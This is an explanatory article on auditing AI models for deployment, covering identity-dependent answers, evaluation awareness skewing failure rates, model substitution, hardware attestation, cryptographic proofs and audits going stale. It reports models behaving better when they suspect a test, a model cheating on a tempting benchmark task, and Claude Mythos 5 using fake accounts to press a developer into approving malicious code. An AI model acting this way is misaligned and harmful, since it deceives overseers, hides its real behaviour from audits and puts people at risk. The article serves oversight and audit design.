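An auditor who reliably finds planted flaws can still misjudge a product, because the model may behave differently with an auditor than with the doctors at a hospital that uses it. In August 2026, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues showed that a model's answers to identical questions can depend on who seems to be asking.

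Models often have some information about who is using them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shows the model the email address of anyone who has logged in with an Anthropic account. Models can also recognise some people from their writing style alone.

### The same tasks for 280 users

The researchers put together 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and invented ordinary Americans. In Claude Code, the model saw an email address and a short note of the user's name and job. It then did about 100 items of each of four tasks:

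- say what it would do in an ethical dilemma, and how confident it was that it would really do so
- estimate its chance of solving a very hard exam question
- grade an AI assistant's answer out of ten
- respond to a request that might or might not be harmful

Claude Sonnet 5 was less confident with well-known AI people than with ordinary users, by an average of 1.4 percentage points when predicting whether it would act as it had said and 1.5 points when predicting whether it would solve the exam question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did the grading, also graded answers 0.11 points lower with the well-known people. These differences are too consistent to be chance, but few customers would notice them.

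Some individuals made a much larger difference. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious when the user appeared to be Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of the AI industry. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effects. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that any of these people had sought special treatment and think the effect is almost certainly an accident of training.

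The team then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Of these, 22 gave less confident answers about their own behaviour to a user presented as Askell than to ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. No model showed a statistically significant increase in confidence.

But the identities with the largest effect vary between models. When the researchers ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Askell ranked 45th. The safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect, followed by an invented person with an email address at Redwood Research. The invented person's high rank may be partly luck, since the same identity ranked 37th on Claude. Still, the result suggests that auditors from a safety organisation could change a model's answers just by logging in with their work email.

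The user's identity often appeared in older models' written reasoning, in 64% of cases for GLM-4.6 and 30% for Claude Opus 4.5. The rate was below 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models, although their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. Some of the decline could be because companies often show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning. But when the researchers switched off Sonnet 5's reasoning, about 80% of the average shift in confidence remained, so an auditor can't rely on reading the reasoning to detect the effect.

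The hospital shouldn't draw strong conclusions from this experiment. Zhong and colleagues mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they graded, not how well they did a job. The researchers also chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot and dropped several that had not. The dropped tasks tended to have clearer right answers, as summarising a patient's allergies does.

The grading result matters more for audits because many auditors use AI models to score test results. Asking the model to be objective only narrowed the gap, but three of four detailed marking schemes eliminated it.

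Many safety tests use invented names and companies, so they would miss a model that misbehaved only with particular real people.

### How the gap distorts a failure rate

A model may also notice that it is being tested. Zhong and colleagues told Claude that some invented users had the job of testing it for bad behaviour. Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 3.8 points, and in 48% of responses to some of these users, it mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation.

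Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital's software leaves something important out of 1% of summaries when the model suspects a test, and out of 5% when it does not. The model suspects a test in 80% of the auditor's cases but in only 5% of real ones. The auditor will measure a failure rate of 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 5% = 1.8%. The hospital's actual failure rate will be 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.8%.

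More testing doesn't help. With 10,000 test cases, the auditor could report a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 2.1%, which is precise and wrong. In general, the audit understates the failure rate by

(*q*ₐ − *q*ᵤ) × (*b* − *a*)

where *q*ₐ and *q*ᵤ are the shares of cases in which the model suspects a test, in the audit and in use, and *a* and *b* are its failure rates with and without suspicion. Here that is 0.75 × 4 points, or 3 points. If suspicion makes no difference to behaviour, the error is zero however often the model suspects a test.

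Discarding the cases in which the model's reasoning mentions a test works only if the model mentions every suspicion. If it mentions a test in just 30% of the test cases, the remaining 70% still include many in which it suspected one without saying so. The failure rate across that 70% is about 2.1%, so discarding the other 30% barely improves the auditor's estimate.

### How often models suspect a test

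Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

Anthropic's own figure is lower but measures something more specific. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each conversation from Anthropic's audit. An AI judge then scored how far the model treated the situation as a test. In 43% of the conversations, the score was high enough to mean that treating it as a test had shaped a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%.

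*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly American levels in a few months. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of Apollo Research's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This drop is not necessarily good news, because the newer model may suspect tests just as often but write its suspicions down less often.

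### What suspicion shows about behaviour

A model that wonders whether it is in a test may behave just as it would have otherwise, so the 96% figure alone does not show the size or direction of any error. Even Anthropic's 43% figure does not show this. Cheema's main complaint is that the company does not say how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better.

Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of a test increased its covert misbehaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% after peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to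 a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

That was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It is still relevant to the AISI and Anthropic figures, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An auditor who saw only the 7% would have missed that the model cheated almost five times as often without the added line.

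OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of behaving well only when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its results, but telling it what the test was for changed them a lot. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

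The two findings may be compatible, since peralice's added line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which partly revealed its purpose. If so, a model that tries to guess what an auditor is looking for can make a product seem too safe if it guesses right, or too dangerous if it guesses wrong. An auditor who knows only that the model was suspicious can't tell which way to correct the result.

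A model's claim to think a situation is unreal should do little to excuse its misbehaviour. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigators advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model claims to think the situation is unreal.

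Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. The cause matters to a hospital choosing a model, because better behaviour that depends on being evaluated would not protect its patients.

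### Realistic tests, real use and internals

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes real conversations from a recent product, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them from a fixed starting point, so the model faces the kinds of requests users actually send. But removing names and email addresses also removes the clues that changed Claude's answers in the Transluce experiment. Old conversations also can't cover uses people haven't thought of yet, and an outside auditor has to get the conversations from the developer or the hospital.

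Auditors can more easily vary who seems to be asking. They could run the same tests while posing in turn as a safety researcher, a doctor and a receptionist, and compare the results. This would have revealed much of what Zhong and colleagues found, though the GLM-5.2 results show how hard it is to guess in advance which identities will change the model's answers.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, does not think test environments are enough. He told Krywko that auditors need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking." Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its experiment, is unconvinced by having people check random samples of real use. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," he said.

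Each is right about a different question. In the earlier example, hospital staff who compared 500 real summaries with the full notes would expect to find about 24 with serious omissions, enough to show that the auditor's 1.8% was too low. No test could give them as reliable a figure. But the 24 patients would already have been at risk, which is Steinhardt's point. Random samples also miss rare problems. If one summary in a thousand left out an allergy, there would be about a 61% chance that a sample of 500 contained no such case. Sampling is therefore a good way to check an audit's estimate of a known and fairly common failure, but a poor substitute for testing before release. It also requires access to patients' records, which the hospital has and the auditor may not.

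An auditor can also look at real use to judge failures from deliberately difficult tests. Anthropic advises caution about the failure rates from its own automated searches, because those searches look for interesting failures and often adapt the scenarios to particular models. Even if the model never suspected a test, the hospital should not expect to see the failure rate found in such a search.

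Auditors with white-box access can look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but does not write this down, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.2. They can also try to suppress that suspicion inside the model and see whether its behaviour gets worse. This comes closest to measuring *b* − *a* directly, but altering a model's internal activity may change more than its suspicion, and the auditor can't be sure of having removed all of it. Suppressing the idea of a test also may not affect how the model treats a particular user. Meanwhile, the written record is becoming less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening.

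An auditor without access to a model's internals can still run each test twice, with and without an obvious sign that it is a test, and publish both failure rates. A large difference, like the one peralice found, is a clear warning, but a small one is reassuring only if the model did not already suspect that the unmarked version was a test. A model that considers that possibility in 96% of runs probably did suspect it.

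## Proving that the audited model is the one in use

In April 2025, Meta released a language model called Llama 4 Maverick and announced a score that a different version of the model had earned on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare the answers of competing chatbots. The score placed second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement credited it to "an experimental chat version", but the programmer Simon Willison missed this and first reported the ranking as the released model's in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. He then corrected himself.

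LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version came about 32nd when LMArena tested it. Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have been clearer.

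The ranking was accurate for a model that nobody could download. Outsiders discovered the difference quickly because Meta had published the released model's weights, so anyone could test it. The hospital from the earlier example can't test its model this way. Its supplier sends requests to the developer's computers, and each request names the model with a model identifier, which can stay the same when the model behind it changes.

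Some sellers seem to swap models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested three of them closely. Of 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. The identification test can make mistakes, and results from these three resellers are weak evidence about official services. Still, an auditor who had tested Gemini through Google would have learned almost nothing about what the resellers' customers were getting.

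### A signed statement from the hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to tie an audit result to a particular model and then to the answers that users receive. The method uses enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer that run a program in encrypted memory, so that even the computer's operator can't read or alter the program. It also uses digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file. Changing a single weight gives a model a different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to make a second model with the same fingerprint.

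The process has five steps.

1. An enclave starts up from a published software image. The chip signs a statement of which software it loaded, using a secret key that nobody can extract.
2. The developer and the auditor check this statement. The developer then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test program and questions. Neither sees the other's secrets.
3. The enclave runs the tests and produces one overall result.
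4. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement that binds together the fingerprint of the model, the fingerprint of the tests and the result. The enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. When a user later sends a question, a new enclave loads the model and compares its fingerprint with the one in the log. If they differ, the enclave shuts down. If they match, the user gets the answer with a signed statement linking it to the model and its audit result.

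With such a system, the hospital's supplier could keep a signed record for every summary and show it to a regulator after an accident. If LMArena's ranking had included a signed fingerprint, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen within minutes that it was not the model that had been ranked.

For the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, in Amazon's enclaves. These enclaves had little memory and no access to GPUs, the chips that normally run language models, so the team compressed the model, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

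| | Compressed model, enclave | Compressed model, same number of processor cores, no enclave | Uncompressed model, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost of running the model on an ordinary processor, to about 48 times the cost on a GPU. The accuracy figures also vary by chance. On a third set-up without an enclave, the same compressed model answered only 48.6% of the knowledge questions correctly. An attestation can therefore certify a score to a tenth of a percentage point even though another run of the same test might differ by several points.

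Speed is now a much smaller obstacle. Nvidia makes GPUs that work with enclaves, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for one with 70 billion. The 2025 prototype's designers expected trouble with models too big for one GPU, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that also encrypts the links between GPUs. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal despite its name, would use such GPUs to certify a secret model's score on a test, such as one for resistance to malicious instructions.

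The large developers have not offered this to customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such service, and that Google rents out enclaves but does not offer attested answers from its Gemini models. Some developers would also need different chips, since Nvidia's system doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

### What the hospital would still have to trust

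An attestation is only as reliable as the chip maker's security. Researchers have broken enclaves, for example by giving a computer false information about the layout of its memory. Nvidia excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from its guarantee, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out. This matters because the developer, or a cloud company it pays, physically controls the machines. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that users can choose which maker to trust. But each enclave would then hold a copy of the model and the questions, and a flaw in any one design could leak them.

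The hospital would also have to trust the test program. The hardware confirms which program ran, but a program that counted every answer as correct would get an equally valid signature. In this design, the auditor shows the code and questions to a regulator, and the public sees only a fingerprint of them. The hospital therefore has to trust that the regulator read them properly.

Auditing a compressed model leaves another gap. An enclave can certify that it made the compressed model from the full one, and Schnabl and colleagues treat this as grounds for accepting an audit of the compressed model as a good approximation of an audit of the full one. But the certificate doesn't show that the two models behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on knowledge questions, though some of its settings also differed. If the hospital uses the full model,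 the auditor should test that model, which GPU enclaves now make much easier.

Finally, the signature does not necessarily cover the supplier's instructions or search tool, which can change without any effect on the model's fingerprint.

### Tests from the outside

Statistical tests don't require help from the company that runs the model. But an honest service may look suspicious, because companies run the same model with different levels of randomness, penalties for repetition and hidden instructions.

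*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these differences from real substitution. The auditor runs the claimed model on a private computer and calculates how surprising each answer from the service would be if that model had written it. Unusual settings tend to make the whole batch more or less surprising, so the auditor adjusts for the average. A substitute that handles a tenth of the requests produces a few answers that are still very surprising after this adjustment. In one version of the test, the auditor reports a problem if more than five of 200 answers are this surprising.

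An audit with 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and used a few minutes of GPU time. Across 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The table shows how often the test caught services that claimed to run the open model Qwen3.8-27B but sometimes used another one. The researchers simulated the cheating by mixing real answers from both models.

| Substitute | Caught if it gives 10% of answers | Caught if it gives 25% of answers |
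|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from a different model family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, run by an outside company | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its own developer | 0% | 7% |

Doubling the number of requests raised the 69% to 93% but did not improve the last row. This failure is worrying because an auditor may care most about close relatives of the audited model. An old version left running by mistake, for example, could lack a safety fix the auditor checked. When answers were short, the test also passed services that used 4-bit weights. It still did better than two earlier tests, which never caught the 10% substitution when Mei and colleagues made them tolerate the same range of honest settings.

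A more basic limit is that the auditor needs the claimed model's weights. An outsider can compare a reseller's version of a closed model such as Claude or GPT with the developer's official service, as Zhang and colleagues did, but can't tell from this whether the official service still runs the model an auditor examined.

A dishonest company might also recognise the test and send its questions to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends questions that look like ordinary traffic. The previous section described models that behave differently under test, and a company could produce the same result by rerouting questions, even if the model itself can't detect the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares how several outside tests perform against such tricks and suggests secure hardware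 as a possible solution.

### Cryptographic proofs and random checks

A company can also prove mathematically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. It first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the company to one set of weights. It then proves that it did the model's calculations correctly, which mostly means proving that some very large sums are right. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common technique in which the checker sends random challenges. Checking a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 short rounds of challenges, and a company with a wrong total would almost certainly fail.

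Checking a finished proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is slow because the company must account for every intermediate number in a form of exact arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds (roughly 44 minutes) per token, which is a word or part of a word, for a model with 7 billion parameters.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by checking only a small random sample of answers. The company publishes a commitment to its model and, with every answer, a commitment to a small record of how the model chose its words. The auditor asks questions as an ordinary customer, then reveals its identity and demands a proof only after receiving an answer, so the company can't go back and use the right model. The proof measures how far the recorded choices are from those of the committed model. Small differences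 are normal because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from run to run.

In experiments on four open models, the check caught between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller substitute model. It caught only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from the right model run at lower precision than promised. Even these low rates can be enough to expose a cheating company if many answers are checked. Suppose a company cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of the dishonest answers it is applied to. Checking a random answer then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the company, so about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If the check caught 42% of dishonest answers, about 70 checks would give the same chance.

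To avoid accusing honest companies, Guo and colleagues would allow up to three failed checks out of 3,000 a day. They estimate that fewer than one honest answer in 100,000 would fail. But they tested only a few thousand honest answers and extrapolated the rate from the ones that came closest to failing. If the true rate were one in 1,000, an honest company would exceed the limit on about 35% of days. The system should therefore run for a while on companies known to be honest before anyone imposes penalties based on it.

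Keeping the records slowed the models by 1% or less. The checks themselves took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answers, which is practical only because they are so rare. The prototype ran these checks inside an enclave on an Intel processor instead of producing cryptographic proofs. Its error rates are still informative, but a system without trusted hardware would have different overhead.

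Random checks protect customers as a group much better than they protect any one of them. The calculation assumes that the company cheats on at least a tenth of its requests to save money, and that it can't tell the auditor from other customers. A company that gave a cheaper model to only one hospital would probably not be caught, unless the auditor's questions resembled that hospital's.

Proving every answer is becoming more practical. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a free system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. One Nvidia H100 GPU can produce proofs for 110 tokens a second, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. The demonstration used Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model from the ranking episode. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources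 FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference, which is still far too much for a busy service to prove every answer.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that FlashProve covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, while companies serve models that use rounded decimals. The two versions can produce different results in long answers, and when they do, an honest company can't produce a valid proof. Song's alternative checks random parts of the calculation the company actually ran, and also covers hidden instructions and reasoning.

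At Song's default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch coarser cheating, such as sending whole requests to a cheaper model. A company that mixed models this way would have to keep both loaded, but it could still save up to half of the cost. The settings protect the hospital even less, since changing one word can remove an allergy from a summary. Reducing the tolerance to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and even at the default, a proof for a tiny 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a GPU. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, think full proofs are worth producing mainly when an auditor asks for one, and the hospital might likewise want one only after an accident.

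### The right model can still be unsafe

In the hospital's original calculation, perfect proof that its model was the audited one would reduce the risk of a serious flaw from 5.6% to 4.5%. Raising the audit's sensitivity from 60% to 90% would help more, reducing the risk to about 2.9% even if the hospital remained unsure which version it had. Attestation is therefore worth paying for only if the audit is good enough at detecting flaws.

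Proof of identity also doesn't show whether a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Adding a line about a benchmark made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat far less, but its weights, and therefore its fingerprint, stayed the same. Scaramuzza and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests. The tested cars had the same software as the cars on the road, so a fingerprint check would have found nothing wrong.

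The choice of test questions can also make a certificate misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) found that a certified model can pass a test on the audit's data but fail it on fresh data of the same kind.

Luck and colleagues conclude that test data must be independent of both the model and its training data. A simple way to achieve this is for the developer to fix the model and publish its fingerprint before the auditor draws the questions at random. The questions could come from patients' notes written the following week, since the developer can't have prepared the model for notes that did not yet exist.

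An auditor can infer more from a test if the developer has not seen the test records beforehand. If the model summarises 3,000 new, randomly chosen records without a serious omission, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it makes such omissions in fewer than about one in 1,000 records of that kind. If the developer had already seen those records, the same perfect score might show only that the model handles those 3,000. The prototype of Attestable Audits used public tests that were older than the model, so its scores have this weakness even though their signatures are sound.

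Keeping the questions secret, which enclaves do well, offers some of the same protection as having the developer register the model before the auditor draws the questions. But secrecy is harder to verify than the order of these steps, because a question may have leaked from an earlier audit or come from a public source. A public log could show that the developer registered the model first. The auditor would also need new questions for each audit, since a developer that had learned the old ones could prepare its next model for them.

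Fresh questions are expensive because somebody has to collect the records, protect the patients' privacy and pay doctors to mark the summaries. Scores from different sets of questions are also harder to compare. A random sample of ordinary records will contain few of the rare cases in which a mistake could kill someone. The auditor should therefore add deliberately difficult cases, also written after the developer has frozen the model, and report those results separately.

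## How long an audit stays true when the model changes

Proof that the hospital is running the audited model is useful only until somebody changes the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (November 2026), Facchini tested how well an audit result holds up by repeating the same fairness audit three times over 13 months. The study covered models from five developers and used 248,400 requests.

### The same audit, a year later

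Each model played an investor. It read a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names suggested a gender and one of six origins. The university was either a famous one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less famous one in the same country, such as Utah or Sussex. This gave 216 combinations, and each model judged every combination 25 times.

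Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. In the last round, the models also judged pitches from five other industries.

The main finding in 2025 was that the models gave more money to founders from famous universities. Facchini doesn't call this unfair, since investors might have good reasons for such a preference. The preference suited the study because it was large, common to all the models and easy to measure again.

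By September 2026, two of the four original models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same date-stamped name. Facchini sent it the same prompts as before. The average advantage for founders from famous universities had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000. An advantage for founders with French names had disappeared, and the penalty had shrunk by 60% for Chinese universities and by 79% for British ones.

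There is fairly good evidence that something changed, but only weak evidence for any particular change. Taken together, the nine effects in the audit differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). None of the nine changes was individually significant under the strictest test, which allows for the small number of founder names and the number of comparisons. When Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later, the advantage for famous universities changed only about a tenth as much as it had over the year.

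The cause is unknown. OpenAI might have changed the software that runs the model or replaced the model itself. Facchini had kept the 2025 prompts but no record from OpenAI's service of which model had answered them.

The newer models from the same developers also favoured founders from famous universities, but sometimes in a different way. DeepSeek's old model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,400 more. An auditor who looked only at investment size would have reported a big improvement.

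For three of the four developers, including DeepSeek, Facchini tested the successor a year after the original, so other changes during the year might explain part of the difference. Facchini tested OpenAI's two models on the same day. Their results differed overall, but the difference in how much they favoured famous universities was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

### A lasting bias and an expired audit

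Facchini separates two kinds of change. In version drift, the model stays the same but the company runs it differently, for example with a new safety filter or different default settings. In product drift, the model's name starts to refer to a different model, or stops working. In October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but an auditor who looked only at the model's answers would have missed the announcement.

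All 16 of Facchini's test runs on the original pitch showed the preference for famous universities, perhaps because developers train their models on similar data. Facchini therefore argues that a whole class of models shares the bias and that it can outlast any one of them, while the audit result describes one model on one date. An old audit may still be right that a bias exists but wrong about its size or where it appears.

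Facchini proposes two remedies. The first is to audit many models and generations for the same property. This would help an auditor decide what to look for in the next model, but the hospital also needs to know how often its own software fails. An update could remove a flaw specific to one model or introduce a flaw that no earlier model had. The second remedy is to make developers announce changes and state in every response which model produced it.

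The study has a single author and covers one kind of decision. Facchini also developed the theory after collecting the data from the first two rounds, so those data aren't an independent test of it. The study measured bias, which may change faster or slower than a model's willingness to help with a cyberattack or its tendency to leave allergies out of summaries. The results don't show how long audits in general stay valid, but they are a good reason not to assume that an audit still applies just because the model's name hasn't changed.

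### How much warning customers get

Facchini also read the public documents of the five developers and of Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's models. The table shows how much notice each promised before retiring a standard model.

| Company | Minimum notice stated | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Three months' notice for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | Six months | Three months' notice for Mistral Large |
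| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 remained available |
| Together AI | Two to three weeks | Withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its shared service in May 2026 |
| Google | None | Three and a half months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. The companies can edit these promises at any time, and none of the public contracts guaranteed a stable model or a set period of notice of changes. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

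Developers may make smaller changes without warning. According to OpenAI's documents, its infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter a model's answers. Anthropic promises that a fixed version of a model will stay the same, but the promise doesn't cover the infrastructure, filters or default settings.

OpenAI has attached a code called a system fingerprint to some responses to identify the set-up that produced them. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt with the same settings to six model names. Four of the names referred to fixed, dated versions. Even the most stable version returned 37 different codes in two months.

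OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers, and a harmless change of hardware might alter it, so 37 codes don't mean that the model behaved in 37 different ways. A new code is therefore a poor guide to when an audit needs repeating. A hospital that repeated its audit for every new code would never finish, but if it ignored the codes it could miss an important change. OpenAI now describes the codes as deprecated and leaves them out of its newer interface.

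Ristea and Mavroudis point out that even a true safety claim is useless if nobody can tell which system the auditor tested. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually flattering, and the company reversed it within four days. The model kept the same name throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied. After reports in late 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, it remained unclear which version had made the images and which one was supposed to fix the problem.

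### Which findings carry over

A change to a system rarely makes the whole audit worthless. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) sensibly proposes that an update should reopen only the parts of the argument that depend on what changed. This rule might apply to the hospital as follows.

| What changes | Example | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer retrains the model | Everything the audit found about the model's answers |
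| Prompt | The supplier asks for shorter summaries | What the summaries now leave out |
| Filter | The supplier adjusts a check for missing allergies | How many errors the check misses, and how many false alarms it raises |
| Tools | The software starts to search old records | Whether it finds the right records and uses them properly |
| Use | The hospital extends the software to intensive care | Error rates for these patients, and how much harm an error does |

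In all five cases, the auditor can probably reuse much of the original work, such as the definition of a serious omission and the instructions for marking summaries. If the model changes too often for anyone to retest it, the hospital may have to give up the planned use. As *When benchmark inferences do not compose* points out, rapid change doesn't make evidence about an old model apply to a new one.

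A small change outside the model can have a large effect. Suppose the model leaves an allergy out of 2% of summaries, and a separate check catches 95% of these errors. Then 0.1% of summaries reach a doctor with an allergy missing. If the supplier switches to a check that catches only 80%, the figure rises to 0.4%, even though the model's weights are the same. According to Facchini, Anthropic made a change of this kind in July 2026, when it put Claude Fable 5 back into service with a new safety filter and unchanged weights.

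Retesting only the part that changed can also miss problems that arise when parts interact. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends checking for such problems and stating which interactions nobody could test.

A finding may also fail to carry over when the software hasn't changed. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) warns that a passing score suited to one population may not suit another. It compares two cities and finds that the scores to expect from a fair system differed too much for one threshold to work in both. It recommends standardising the procedure for setting the threshold instead of the threshold itself. Likewise, a limit that an auditor chose for adults may not suit a hospital that treats mostly children.

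### Fine-tuning

The hospital's supplier might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of a particular job. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that this can undo safety training even when users have no bad intentions. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several later studies that found the same with ordinary, harmless training examples.

Fine-tuning often makes a model less safe, but how much less is hard to predict. *SafeTune* (2026) tested small open models fine-tuned on subjects such as medicine, law or mathematics. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and subject, the fine-tuned model scored lower than the original on tests of whether it refuses harmful requests. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of high-risk medical questions. One medical version of the model, UltraMedical, gave unsafe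 answers to 61.2%, and another to 4.8%. An auditor who knew only that the supplier had fine-tuned Llama on medical data could not have predicted which rate to expect.

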